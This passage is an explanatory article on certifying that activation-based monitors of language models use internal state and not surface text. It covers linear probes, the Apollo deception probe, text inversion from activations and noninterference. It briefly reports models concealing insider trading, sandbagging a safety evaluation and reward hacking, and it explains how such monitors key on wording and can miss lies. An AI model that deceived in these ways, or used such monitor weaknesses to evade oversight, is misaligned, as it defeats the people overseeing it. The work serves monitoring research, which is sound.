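# Certifying that an activation-based monitor did not secretly rely on surface text

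## What an activation monitor is and why its source of evidence is in doubt

An activation monitor is a classifier that uses the numbers a language model computes while processing text to score a behaviour the developer wants to catch, such as deception or help with a cyberattack. The usual alternative is a text monitor, a second language model that reads the transcript (the text the monitored model read and wrote in one interaction). Several large AI developers now use activation monitors, sometimes alone but more often as a low-compute first filter before a text monitor.

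Activation monitors are appealing partly because a model may compute things that never show in its words, and a monitor with access to the computation might detect them. A good test result does not establish that this happened. The monitor may have relied on the surface text (the words, phrasing and formatting of the transcript) or on some accident of how its makers built the test.

### From tokens to activations

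A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It looks up each token in a table to get a vector, which is a list of thousands of numbers. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, this vector passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention step, which brings in information from earlier tokens, so the vector at "bank" can reflect an earlier mention of a river or a loan. A feed-forward network then transforms the vector at each token separately. The layer adds its output to the existing vector instead of replacing it, and researchers call the running total the residual stream. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the latest token into probabilities for the next token, picks a token, appends it to the input and repeats the process.

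An activation is the vector of numbers a model computes for one token at one layer. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein et al., 2026) describes a monitor for Beam, a model made by Reflection AI. The monitor reads 5,120 numbers per token, all from the input to a single layer. The median conversation in the test set has about 19,200 tokens, or nearly a hundred million numbers. Such lists are opaque to a human reader, as *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) notes, so a program has to read them.

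### From activations to a score

The simplest such program is a linear probe. Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, give the baseline recipe: take a set of labelled examples and fit a logistic regression to the activations at one layer. The result is a list of weights w, as long as the activation x, and a single number b. To score one token, the probe multiplies each number in x by its weight, adds up the products and adds b:

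score = w·x + b

A prompt has many tokens, so the probe must combine them. A baseline probe in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) averages w·x over all tokens and then adds b. The sigmoid function maps the total to a value between 0 and 1, and the monitor raises a flag if that value exceeds a threshold.

In a toy case, each activation has two numbers, the weights are (2, −1), and b = −0.5. A first token with activation (1, 0) gives 2, and a second with activation (0.5, 1) gives 0. Their average is 1, adding b leaves 0.5, and the sigmoid of 0.5 is about 0.62. The monitor would flag this prompt at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.7.

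Logistic regression finds the weights that best separate two sets of examples, and it will use any difference between the sets that shows up in the activations. Nothing in this procedure specifies that the difference must be deception or harm, which is the main reason the source of a monitor's evidence is in doubt.

Plain averaging also has a more practical weakness. When Kramár and colleagues placed attack requests inside very long prompts full of code, the averaging probe missed 99% of them, presumably because averaging over so many tokens diluted the few telling ones. The probe they selected for further work, which computes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and keeps the highest, missed 3%. Alfano and colleagues instead use a small recurrent network, which carries a memory from token to token. These designs are no longer linear, but they have the same input and the same kind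 of output, and the same question about their evidence applies.

### Thresholds, false alarms and AUROC

The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that the monitor flags. Developers usually decide how many false alarms they will accept, set the threshold to match, and report what share of harmful cases the monitor catches. That share means little without the false-positive rate. With a threshold set to flag at most 5% of harmless conversations in a calibration set, the Beam monitor caught 93.1% of harmful passages in the test set, compared with 65.0% when the limit was 1%.

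When deceptive conversations are rare, even a low false-positive rate can make most flags wrong. Given a million honest conversations and a hundred deceptive ones, a monitor with a 1% false-positive rate that catches 97 of the hundred will also flag 10,000 honest conversations, so fewer than one flag in a hundred is right. This is why Kramár and colleagues gave a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of a missed attack when choosing their threshold.

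AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUC) summarizes a monitor's performance across all thresholds. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores above a randomly chosen negative one. A value of 1 means perfect separation, 0.5 is chance, and 0 means the ranking is completely reversed (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026, *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*). Because AUROC covers every threshold, it can overstate how well a monitor performs at the strict thresholds that matter in use. Alfano and colleagues found that their probe had the highest AUROC of the methods they compared on a set of short cybersecurity requests, but three text monitors did better at false positive rates below 10%.

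AUROC also measures only the order of the scores, not what produced it. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), an audit of activation monitors for AI agents, cites earlier work to make the point that even a monitor with an AUC of 0.998 may not be identifying malicious content.

### Why developers want them

One reason is that the monitored model has already computed its activations while answering, so the only extra work is running the probe. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* that linear probes did about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the monitored model, with almost no extra computation. Kramár and colleagues estimated that their probes for Gemini needed less than a ten-thousandth of the computation of prompting a language model to do the same job, with comparable accuracy. Google has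 since deployed probes informed by this work in versions of Gemini that the public uses.

A monitor slightly slows a system that holds each token back until its score arrives. Alfano and colleagues measured a 4.8% loss of output with 64 simultaneous users when the probe shared a processor with the model, and a 0.6% loss when the probe had its own.

Other developers use probes as the first stage of a longer monitoring process. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Anthropic in which a linear probe screens every exchange and passes the suspicious ones to a second stage that uses more compute. The system used about a fortieth as much compute as the baseline, a single large classifier, and flagged 0.05% of production traffic in a trial. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as "Layer 0" of the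 company's internal monitoring, below a model-based reviewer and an investigative agent.

The other reason is the hope of catching what a model does not put into words. Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* that monitoring outputs is not enough, because a model could produce harmless-looking text while its internal reasoning is misaligned. There is some evidence that activations hold such safety-relevant information. In a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a tool that translates activations into English, and they report cases where the model believed it was being evaluated but did not write this. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports that reward hacking (gaming the measure that scores a task) is accompanied by a clear internal signal, and that probes detect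 it.

If the goal is to save money, it hardly matters what the probe picks up. A probe that detects telltale wording at a tiny fraction of the price of a language model is useful as a first filter. It matters much more if the goal is to catch what the text doesn't reveal, because a probe that relies on wording will fail when the wording looks innocent, and those are the cases for which people wanted access to the model's internals.

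### The Apollo deception probe

The best-known attempt to detect deception this way comes from Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, where Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained linear probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. They used contrasting pairs as training data, which *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail. Both members of a pair contain the same factual statement, such as one beginning "The blue whale is the", presented as if the model had written it. The system prompt (the instructions that come before the conversation) tells the model to pretend to be an honest person in one member and a deceptive person in the other. The probe learns to tell which instruction was present. The training data leaves out the last five tokens of each statement so that the probe cannot simply learn whether the statement turns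 out to be true.

The test cases were much more complex than the training data. Llama concealed insider trading in one and deliberately underperformed on a safety evaluation in another. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues report AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999. With the threshold set for a 1% false-positive rate on chat unrelated to deception, the probe caught 95–99% of the deceptive responses. The researchers still judged this performance insufficient for a robust defence.

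*Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Apollo Research's short summary of its work, reports that the probe fired far less on answers to everyday requests unrelated to deception. The researchers took this as a sign that it may partly detect "deception-related" text, not only deceptive text. The probe also fired on honest confessions of earlier deception and, for reasons they could not easily explain, on at least one plainly honest answer. GPT-4o, given only the transcript, did about as well as the best probes.

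The warning applies to the 1% false-positive rate, which came from ordinary chat that was not about deception. That rate doesn't estimate how often the probe would flag an honest conversation about deception, such as one with a user who wants help reporting a fraud. An organisation that assumes the rate holds everywhere could get more false alarms than it expects.

Later tests of the recipe have had mixed results. Natarajan and colleagues, using a smaller model, got a mean AUC of 0.689 over ten deception datasets, with 0.984 on one and 0.374 on another. Von Klinski and colleagues used the same Llama model as the earlier work and found that AUC fell from 0.862 to 0.438 when true and false answers followed the same role-play instruction.

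### One score, several possible sources

Suppose an insurer runs an assistant that answers customers' questions about their claims, and its engineers train a probe to flag misleading replies. They test it on 500 misleading and 500 honest conversations and get an AUROC of 0.97. The score alone doesn't let them conclude that the probe has found something in the model's internal state that correlates with misleading someone, because there are three other ways to get 0.97.

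The program that produces the score may also read the transcript, even if nobody intended to deceive. For example, if the activation files for some long conversations went missing, an engineer might write a fallback that sends those conversations to a language model and stores its verdicts in the same column as the probe's scores. The fallback is a side path, a route by which text or labels reach the score without passing through the activations. Some systems combine the two kinds of evidence on purpose. Kramár and colleagues describe one that sends the probe's uncertain cases to a language model, and the second stage of Anthropic's system pairs a probe with a separate classifier. Both teams are open about this, and it is sensible engineering, but the accuracy of the whole system doesn't measure how well the monitor would do using activations alone.

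The test conversations may also have given away the answers. The engineers needed 500 misleading conversations, and the easy way to get them is to tell the assistant to mislead. If every misleading conversation begins with an instruction to protect the company's money at the customer's expense, and no honest one does, a probe can reach 0.97 by detecting the instruction. (The Apollo training prompts reveal the label in a similar way.) Real customer conversations will contain no such instruction, so the probe may lose its accuracy on them. Inspecting the insurer's code would not reveal this problem, because in this case the program does read only activations.

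Even if the code is clean and the engineers have removed every giveaway of that sort, misleading replies about insurance claims may still rely on stock phrases such as "our records indicate". The model computes its activations from the tokens, so the activations contain information about these phrases, and logistic regression will use that information if it helps to separate misleading replies from honest ones. The monitor would then flag an honest refusal that uses stock phrases and miss a lie written in plain, friendly words.

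Apollo Research's warning concerns this last possibility, which is hard to rule out from accuracy figures. An interpretability researcher's post, *rogue ai agents is surface level monitoring enough*, describes probes that predicted whether an AI agent's next use of a tool was risky, with 90.3% accuracy on one open model. The internal features behind the predictions included signals about password changes and account permissions. Both are risky areas for an agent, but they also have their own vocabulary, and the post raises the question of whether such probes partly recover evidence that was already in the text.

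Someone certifying the insurer's monitor could check the program for the fallback and the data for the telltale instruction. But no inspection could show that the activations are free of the stock phrases, because the model computes the activations from the text containing those phrases. It is therefore unclear what anyone could certify about where the monitor's evidence comes from.

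## Why activations always carry the text, and what can still be claimed

A buyer of the insurer's monitor might ask for a certificate that the monitor had no access to the text. If "access" means having the information in the text, nobody can honestly sign one for a monitor that reads activations, because someone with the model's weights can often reconstruct the transcript from the activations. Weaker claims are still possible, but they depend on what a particular reader can do with the activations.

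### The data-processing inequality

Information theory measures how much one thing reveals about another by the drop in uncertainty. Write X for the transcript and Y for the correct label, such as "misleading" or "honest". The mutual information between them is

I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

where H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label before reading the transcript, in bits, and H(Y|X) is the average uncertainty left afterwards. If half of the insurer's conversations are misleading, H(Y) is 1 bit. Suppose that even a perfect reader of the transcripts is always left with odds of nine to one. Then about 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, and the transcripts hold about 0.53 bits about the label.

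By the data-processing inequality, computing on data can't increase this quantity. If the activations are A = f(X), then I(A;Y) ≤ I(X;Y), because anyone who has X can compute f(X) and then do whatever someone with A could do. So the activations in this example hold at most 0.53 bits about the label, however large the model is.

This also applies to things the model never writes. Suppose the assistant quotes a figure while one of its layers represents the figure as false. The transcript and the weights together determine that representation, so anyone with both could recover it by rerunning the model. In the information-theoretic sense, the transcript contains the evidence, even if no human reader could find it.

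The inequality needs f to be a fixed function of the transcript. If the activations also depend on something else, U, the limit rises to I(X,U;Y), and the activations may hold information that the transcript lacks.

Sampling noise is usually harmless here. The model picks its tokens partly at random, but the transcript records the picks, and the randomness affects later activations only through those picks. Noise that is independent of the label, given the transcript, can't add information about the label. This changes if the developer deletes some sampled text from the record, such as the model's private reasoning, because later activations can still depend on the deleted text.

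Hidden context is a more common exception. If a system prompt orders the assistant to mislead and the text monitor receives only the conversation that follows, the activations can carry the order while the visible text does not. Even then, the visible text may reveal something about the order. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, prove that under mild conditions and with unlimited data, responses sampled under a hidden system prompt identify that prompt. In their experiments, a model was instructed to love a certain animal but wrote only number sequences. Using 10,000 such responses per animal, far more text than a monitor has when judging one conversation, their method recovered a prompt naming the animal in 18 of 20 runs.

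The last exception is when the weights are unknown. If someone has secretly trained one of two copies of the assistant to mislead, the copies compute different activations from the same transcript, so the activations can reveal which copy is running when the transcript can't. This exception doesn't apply to a monitor attached to one model with fixed weights.

### Different prompts almost never share an activation

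The inequality sets a maximum, and activations could in principle fall well short of it by discarding most of the text. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that they almost never discard any. The theorem covers decoder-only transformers, the kind in which each token's vector depends only on that token and earlier ones. It assumes

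- a finite vocabulary and a maximum prompt length,
- building blocks that are real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness,
- starting weights drawn at random from a continuous distribution,
- a finite number of gradient-descent training steps, with step sizes between 0 and 1.

Under these assumptions, with probability one, any two different prompts produce different vectors at the last token of the final layer, so the map from prompts to these vectors is injective.

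The proof takes two prompts and treats the squared distance between their last-token vectors as a function of the weights. This function is real-analytic, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. Finding one setting of the weights that separates the prompts rules out the first case. If the prompts differ at the last token, Nikolaou and colleagues choose weights that make the last-token vector just that token's embedding plus its position embedding. If the prompts differ earlier, they set an attention head to carry information from the first mismatched token to the last position. Random starting weights therefore have zero probability of giving the two prompts the same vector. Because there are finitely many prompts up to the maximum length, the probability that any pair shares a vector is also zero.

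Training doesn't move the weights onto a collision either, because a gradient step never maps a region of weight space with positive volume to a set with zero volume. Somebody could still build a collision by hand, for example by giving two tokens identical embeddings.

If no two transcripts share their activations, then the transcript is itself a function of the activations, so the data-processing inequality applies in both directions and I(A;Y) = I(X;Y). *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) reached the same conclusion for BERT, an older language model, by assuming that its vectors were unique. Monitors often read a middle layer instead of the last one, and *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) extends the result to each layer separately. At any given layer, either every setting of the weights gives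 at least two transcripts the same activations, or almost none does.

Nikolaou and colleagues also looked for collisions in real models. They took 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web text, code and other sources, compared the last-token vectors of about 5 billion pairs, and found no collisions. The collision threshold was a distance of 0.000001, while the closest two vectors in Llama-3.1-8B were 0.001 apart at the first layer and 0.620 apart at the last. For a harder test on two smaller models, they took the ten prompts with the closest vectors and added every possible next token to each. This gave over 343 billion pairs per model by their count, and again none collided. Both tests covered a tiny fraction of possible prompts, so they support the theorem but don't prove that any particular model satisfies it.

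### Recovering the words

Nikolaou and colleagues turned the theorem into an algorithm, SipIt, which uses the model's weights to recover a prompt from the vectors of all its tokens at one layer. Suppose the hidden text begins "our records indicate". The first vector depends only on the first token, so SipIt runs candidate tokens through the model until one of them, "our", reproduces the stored vector. It then keeps "our" fixed and tries candidates for the second position until "records" matches, and repeats this for each later position. For a prompt of T tokens, the number of trials is at most T times the vocabulary size. In practice, SipIt uses gradients to choose which candidates to try first.

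SipIt recovered every token in 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, run through the small GPT-2 model. It took 28 seconds per prompt on average, while trying the candidates in random order took over an hour.

Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, tested a slower variant on the same small model. Their method uses gradient descent to adjust an input vector that need not match any real token. Once the model's output at that position matches the stored one, the method picks a nearby real token. It recovered 66.9% of ten-token prompts exactly in its baseline setting and 97.5% with more steps and a wider choice of candidates. SipIt recovered all 100 prompts in a shared set and was 27 to 47 times faster.

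Most of the errors fell on very common tokens such as "the", "and" and the comma, while names, technical terms and numbers were recovered almost perfectly. This matters for monitoring because the words most likely to reveal a topic are among the easiest to recover.

Both methods use a vector for every token. The Beam monitor also reads a vector for every token, at one layer, so a file of its inputs should be treated as roughly as sensitive as the conversations themselves. A probe that reads one layer at one token gets much less of the text in practice. The theorem implies that this single vector identifies the whole prompt, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave finding an efficient way to invert it to future work.

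Zhao, He and colleagues (2025), in *Rep2Text*, measured how much text a trained decoder can recover from such a vector. They trained a small network to convert the last token's vector into inputs for a second language model, which then tried to reconstruct the text. For 16-token passages from Wikipedia, it recovered roughly half the words. With Llama-3.1-8B, the share fell from about 60% for 8-token passages to 36% for 64-token ones, though the reconstructions mostly kept the topic. For a passage listing submissions to the 37th Academy Awards for Best Foreign Language Film, the reconstruction named the right prize but the wrong year, the 80th awards. When the researchers trained the decoder on vectors paired with unrelated passages, it performed far worse, so the original decoder wasn't just writing plausible Wikipedia text. These figures are lower bounds, since a better decoder might recover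 more.

### Rounding

The theorem treats weights and activations as real numbers with unlimited digits, but computers round them. Von Strauss gives a rule for when rounding activations is safe. If m is the smallest distance between any two prompts' vectors, d is the number of entries in each vector, and the rounding step is smaller than m/√d, no two of those prompts will round to the same vector. For Llama-3.1-8B, d is 4,096, so the step must be less than a 64th of the smallest distance.

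Von Strauss then tested the instruction-tuned version of that model on prompts cut from a pool of 100,000 texts. No pairs collided at the model's normal precision or with activations rounded to 8 bits, but 1,713 pairs collided with activations rounded to 4 bits. Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions at 4 bits, but they rounded the weights, which changes the model slightly and still leaves its activations at a higher precision than 4 bits.

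So a monitor that stores very coarse activations may lose the difference between some transcripts. But a collision only makes two particular prompts indistinguishable. The activations still carry much of the wording, so a probe can tell most texts with "our records indicate" from most texts without it.

We therefore can't certify, in the information-theoretic sense, that the monitor had no access to the text. An engineer could add noise to the activations or compress them until little of the text remained, but by the same inequality they would then hold no more information about deception than before, and probably less.

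### Information that a limited reader can use

A good reply to all this is that mutual information is the wrong measure, because it assumes a reader with unlimited computing power who knows the true distribution of the data. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the example of encrypted messages intercepted from an enemy. The messages have high mutual information with the enemy's plans, because unlimited computation would break the code, but they are useless to an analyst who can't break it. Decrypting them adds no mutual information, but it makes the information they already contain usable.

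Xu and colleagues define usable information relative to a family V of allowed prediction rules, such as all logistic regressions. H_V(Y|X) is the lowest average surprise, in bits, that any rule in V achieves when it predicts Y from X. H_V(Y) is the same quantity when the rule gets no input. The V-information is the difference:

I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X)

If V contains every possible rule, this quantity is ordinary mutual information. For smaller families, computation can increase it, violating the data-processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains that in such cases a processed feature creates no new information and only makes existing information easier to use.

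For example, if the input is twenty random bits and the label is whether the number of 1s is odd, the input determines the label, so the mutual information is 1 bit. But any linear score on the bits has an AUROC of exactly 0.5. Flipping every bit leaves the parity unchanged, since k ones become 20 − k, but reverses the order of the scores. Each odd–even pair that the score ranks correctly therefore has a mirror pair that it ranks wrongly. The best logistic regression does no better than answering "50%" every time, so the V-information is zero.

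Suppose a model reads the same bits, counts the 1s and stores the parity as one number in its activations. A logistic regression on the activations now gets the full bit. The probe has found something in the activations that a linear reader of the text could not find, but the information was in the text all along, and a text reader that can count would have found it too.

Researchers had a similar argument about probes for grammar. Pimentel and colleagues held that probing should estimate mutual information, so a bigger probe is always better. They thought that probing itself was in doubt because text and activations have equal mutual information with the property being probed, and they called for a proper definition of "ease of extraction". Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, concluded instead that mutual information was never the goal. They point out that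 giving every sentence its own serial number preserves as much mutual information with any property as BERT's vectors do, but is obviously less useful.

*A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (Pimentel and Cotterell, 2021) then revised the earlier position. Its new measure depends on how much training data the reader has had, and doesn't satisfy the data-processing inequality. With very little data, a reader can do worse with BERT's long vectors than with vectors from a much simpler model, because it overfits.

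For monitoring, I_V is the more relevant quantity, since a linear probe trained on a few thousand examples is very limited in what it can extract from activations. But it doesn't show that the probe ignores wording, because a stock phrase can be just as easy to extract as a deceptive plan, and perhaps easier. Probing later layers may help somewhat. Hewitt and colleagues found that in RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, the part-of-speech information a linear probe could get from word identity alone faded in later layers, while information that depended on context lasted longer. That result concerns grammar in a small model, so it is weak evidence about deception probes.

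### Four claims that a certificate could make

The statement "The monitor uses the model's internal state and not the text" conflates at least four claims. Each can be true when the other three are false, and the insurer's monitor can illustrate all four.

The channel claim is that text and labels reach the deployed monitor's score only through the declared activations. Swapping the transcript or labels while keeping the activations fixed would not change the score, a property that security researchers call noninterference. The claim holds for the insurer's monitor if the program reads only activation files, even when the probe has learned only to detect the instruction to protect the company's money. In that case, the other three claims fail because the instruction leaked the labels, the probe responds to wording, and a keyword search would do equally well.

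The evaluation claim is that label leakage, meaning information about the answers that won't be available in use, did not inflate the reported accuracy. Suppose the engineers remove the instruction and test once on new, carefully labelled customer conversations. They get an AUROC of 0.80, which is a fair estimate. But the channel claim fails because the program still falls back to a language model for some conversations. On the others, the probe responds to stock phrases, and a simple word-counting classifier also reaches 0.80.

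The content claim is that the monitor responds to the target property and not to wording that usually goes with it. Rewording a misleading reply should leave its score roughly unchanged, and making the reply honest in similar words should lower it. The words can't be identical, because with fixed weights an identical transcript gives identical activations. This claim can hold for a monitor with a side path. Suppose the language model in the insurer's program largely determines the score, and it judges well whether a reply misleads, whatever the phrasing. The content claim then holds even though the activations contribute nothing that the same language model doesn't get from the transcript. It also holds even though the reported 0.97 is too high, because the engineers chose the model's threshold and prompt by looking at the test answers.

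The added-value claim is that the activations allow better prediction than the transcript alone gives to a stated text reader. Hewitt and colleagues supply a suitable form for it. Train one classifier on the text reader's features T together with the activations A, train another on T with zeros in place of A, and subtract:

added value = Perf([T; A]) − Perf([T; 0])

Here Perf is performance on held-out cases. Simply comparing a probe on A with a classifier on T could miss a real contribution from the activations, because activations that help only with the cases the classifier gets wrong may do worse than the text when used alone.

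This can be the only claim that holds. Suppose the text reader counts single words and ignores their order. On new conversations it gets an AUROC of 0.70, and adding the activations raises this to 0.75 because the probe recognises whole stock phrases. The activations add value over this reader, but that value comes entirely from wording. The deployed program still has its side path to the transcript, and the advertised 0.97 came from a test set that contained copies of training conversations.

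How much the activations add depends heavily on the choice of text reader. A reader with the model's weights and enough computing time could rerun the model on the transcript and obtain the same activations, which would reduce the added value to zero. The size of a gain also needs a scale. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes placing a probe's score between a floor, the score predicted from declared simple inputs, and a ceiling, the score achievable from the full input. If the ceiling is 0.7, a score of 0.6 covers half of the available range when the floor is 0.5, but shows nothing beyond the simple inputs when the floor is 0.6. Garg applied a floor computed from the text to four influential studies of what language models represent, including one on truth, and found that the text largely explained some of their claims while others held up.

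## Stating the boundary as noninterference

The channel claim is the easiest of the four to state exactly, because security researchers have worked on similar claims for decades. Builders of military computers wanted a guarantee that someone cleared only for public documents could learn nothing from the activity of someone handling secrets on the same machine. The channel claim is a similar guarantee about a conversation's words and a monitor's score, except that the words are supposed to affect the score, but only through the model.

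### The 1982 definition

*Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) describes a machine shared by several users. Each user issues commands, which change the machine's state, and sees some output. A group of users G does not interfere with a group H if nothing G does affects what H can see.

In symbols, let w be a sequence of commands from any users, and let out(w, u) be what user u sees after the machine has carried them out. Let P_G(w) be the same sequence with every command from G deleted. Then G does not interfere with H if

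out(w, u) = out(P_G(w), u)

for every sequence w and every user u in H. The same idea works for a set of commands. Suppose the commands that create, change or delete a certain file do not interfere with Alice, and the file doesn't exist at the start. Then Alice will always see "no such file", whatever anyone else has done with it.

The definition describes behaviour and doesn't mention permissions. In *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, Rushby (1992) counts this as an advantage over earlier definitions based on who may read or write what, because a system could follow those rules fully and still be obviously insecure.

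Noninterference is far too strict for the insurer's monitor, though. Let G be whoever supplies the conversation's text, and let H be the monitor. Noninterference would then require the score to stay the same even if the whole conversation were deleted, so the monitor would have to give every conversation the same score.

### Allowing an intermediary

Governments have this problem when they want to release part of a secret document. In one of Rushby's examples, information may move freely up from Unclassified to Top Secret, but it may move down only through a trusted component called the Downgrader. Top Secret activity can therefore affect what a Confidential user sees only indirectly.

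Another example is a device that encrypts messages before they go out on a network. Messages arrive unencrypted on the Red side and leave from the Black side. The body of each message goes through an encryption unit, Crypto. The header goes through a separate unit, Bypass, because it has to stay readable for the network to route the message. Red may affect Black only through these two units.

The 1982 definition can't express this policy. If Red doesn't interfere with Black, Black can't observe anything Red does, even through Crypto. Rushby shows that the only sensible way to satisfy all the rules is to split the intermediary into two isolated halves, one that receives from Red and one that sends to Black. The equivalent for a monitor would be a model whose activations didn't depend on its input text.

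Haigh and Young found a better definition in the 1980s, and Rushby adopted it while correcting the theory around it. It is called intransitive noninterference because A may be allowed to affect B, and B to affect C, without A being allowed to affect C directly. The equation stays the same, but fewer commands are deleted. A command from A is deleted only if no permitted chain of later commands could have carried its effect to C.

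For an activation monitor, the policy is:

- text may affect the model,
- the model may affect the monitor,
- text may not affect the monitor directly.

Labels must not affect the model or the monitor. If a customer's message arrives and the model then processes it, the definition keeps the message in the sequence, so the message is allowed to change the score. If another message arrives after the model's last run, the definition deletes it, and the score must be the same with or without it.

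Rushby also gives an example of how hard it can be to see a side path. Three registers u, v and x start at zero. One user sets u to 1, another sets v to 2, and an intermediary stores their sum in x. A fourth user then prints x. In an insecure variant, the fourth user's command ignores x and adds u and v directly. If everyone acts in that order, both versions print 3. They differ only when x is out of date. For example, if the fourth user prints after u and v are set but before the intermediary has acted, the secure version prints 0 and the insecure one prints 3.

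### Van der Meyden's objection

Haigh and Young's definition turned out to be too permissive. Suppose the insurer runs two models, one that reads the customer's messages and one that reads the claims handler's notes, and both send activations to one monitor. Neither model has information about whether the customer or the handler wrote first, so if the monitor's output depends on that order, the information must have reached it some other way. The definition still accepts the system, because once both models have run, it keeps both texts in the sequence in their original order.

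This is adapted from a counterexample by the computer scientist Ron van der Meyden. *The Complexity of Intransitive Noninterference*, by Eggert, van der Meyden and colleagues, explains the original, which has two secret sources, each with its own downgrader. A low-security user learns the order of two secret events, although the two downgraders couldn't work it out even by pooling everything they are permitted to know.

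Van der Meyden's repair, TA-security, gives each party a record of the most it could legitimately know. Whenever a party acts, everyone it may affect records the action and everything the acting party could have known at that moment. A system is secure if what each party sees depends only on that party's record. In the insurer's case, each model's record contains only its own text, so the monitor's record doesn't show who wrote first.

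TA-security is still too loose for the channel claim. A model that has received a message could know all of it, so the monitor's record includes the whole message. A monitor that waited for the model to run and then opened the transcript file would satisfy TA-security.

*A comparison of semantic models for intransitive noninterference* (van der Meyden, 2007) also discusses TO-security, a stricter version in which the intermediary passes on only what it has observed. Eggert and colleagues prove that no algorithm can decide TO-security for every finite-state system, while TA-security can be decided in polynomial time. If we define the model's observations as its declared activations, TO-security allows the score to depend only on those activations, which sounds like the channel claim.

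But different transcripts almost never produce the same activations, so in the runs that actually occur, anything the monitor could compute from the text is also a function of the activations. The monitor that opens the transcript file therefore passes again. To rule out that monitor, we have to consider activations paired with text that did not produce them.

### The channel claim as a formula

A monitor takes some inputs and returns a score, so we can do without sequences of commands. Let a be the declared activations for one conversation. Let e be everything else the program can read while it runs, including the transcript, the label column, file names, settings, the clock and the probe's weights. The channel claim for a monitor M is

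M(a, e) = M(a, e′) whenever e and e′ differ only in text or labels.

This must hold for every a, even when the text in e′ comes from a different conversation. The monitor that opens the transcript file now fails, because its score changes with the text while a stays the same.

The probe's weights are the same in e and e′. They depend on the training labels, so in a sense the labels have already affected every score. But the formula covers only the finished monitor, so label leakage during training belongs under the evaluation claim.

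Someone also has to decide what counts as a. This decision, together with the evidence that the separation holds, is the provenance boundary. If a includes the transcript, any monitor passes and the claim is worthless. The definition of a should also cover the case where activations are missing. The insurer's fallback then reads the transcript, so the formula fails even if it holds in every other case. If the program returned "no score" instead, the formula would hold.

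### Why a log can't establish it

The formula compares two runs, but a log entry describes only one. Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, point out that noninterference is not a property of individual runs, because whether one run is acceptable depends on what the system does in another. They call a property of a whole set of runs a hyperproperty. The channel claim is a 2-safety hyperproperty, which means that any violation shows up in some pair of runs. Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, makes the same point about safety monitors that read one transcript to judge whether a system leaked another customer's data, since a single run can prove neither a leak nor its absence.

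Suppose the insurer's log shows a score of 0.62 for a reply containing "our records indicate". The log entry would be the same whether the program computed that score from the activations or returned it after searching for the phrase.

Even a million log entries do little to establish noninterference, because a useful comparison needs the same activations with different text, and ordinary use almost never produces such a pair. Labels are a partial exception, because a reviewer might correct a label and rerun the monitor on the same conversation, but for text somebody has to create the pair deliberately.

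Instead of testing the claim, one can try to prove it. A verification tool can join two copies of the program, give them the same activations but different text, and try to prove that their scores always match. This technique, called self-composition, turns a claim about two runs into an ordinary claim about one run of a larger program. Another method, called unwinding, checks conditions on single steps, for example that a command from a forbidden source never changes anything the protected party can see. *Dynamic Intransitive Noninterference Revisited* (Eggert and van der Meyden, 2016) reports that several large projects have verified intransitive noninterference for separation kernels, which are small programs that keep the parts of a computer apart. A linear probe is simple enough that a proof seems feasible, but the software around it, including file handling, batching and numerical libraries,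 is much harder to cover.

### The swap test

The swap test applies the formula directly to a running monitor:

1. Store the activations for a conversation, along with everything else the monitor can read.
2. Run the monitor twice without changing anything, to check that the score repeats.
3. Replace the text with another conversation's text everywhere it appears outside the activations, and run the monitor again. Do the same with the labels.
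4. Compare the raw scores, and count an error or a missing score as a change.

The text has to be replaced after the model has run. Otherwise the activations change too, and the score would be expected to change with them. The test should compare raw scores because a score can move from 0.55 to 0.95 without changing a flag set at 0.5. One of the two runs should also use the original text. If both used mismatched text, a program that reads the text only when it matches the activations would pass the test.

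Suppose the insurer's engineers find that averaging over every token dilutes the signal. They instead average only over relevant words, which they find by searching the transcript for "claim", "denied" and "payment". The list of positions the probe uses is called a token mask. The probe has the weights (2, −1) and b = −0.5 from the earlier toy case, and for simplicity each word is one token.

| Position | Stored activation | w·x | Original text | Replacement text |
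|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 1) | −1 | Your | Payment |
| 2 | (1, 0) | 2 | claim | follows |
| 3 | (0.5, 1) | 0 | was | claim |
| 4 | (1, 1) | 1 | denied | approval |

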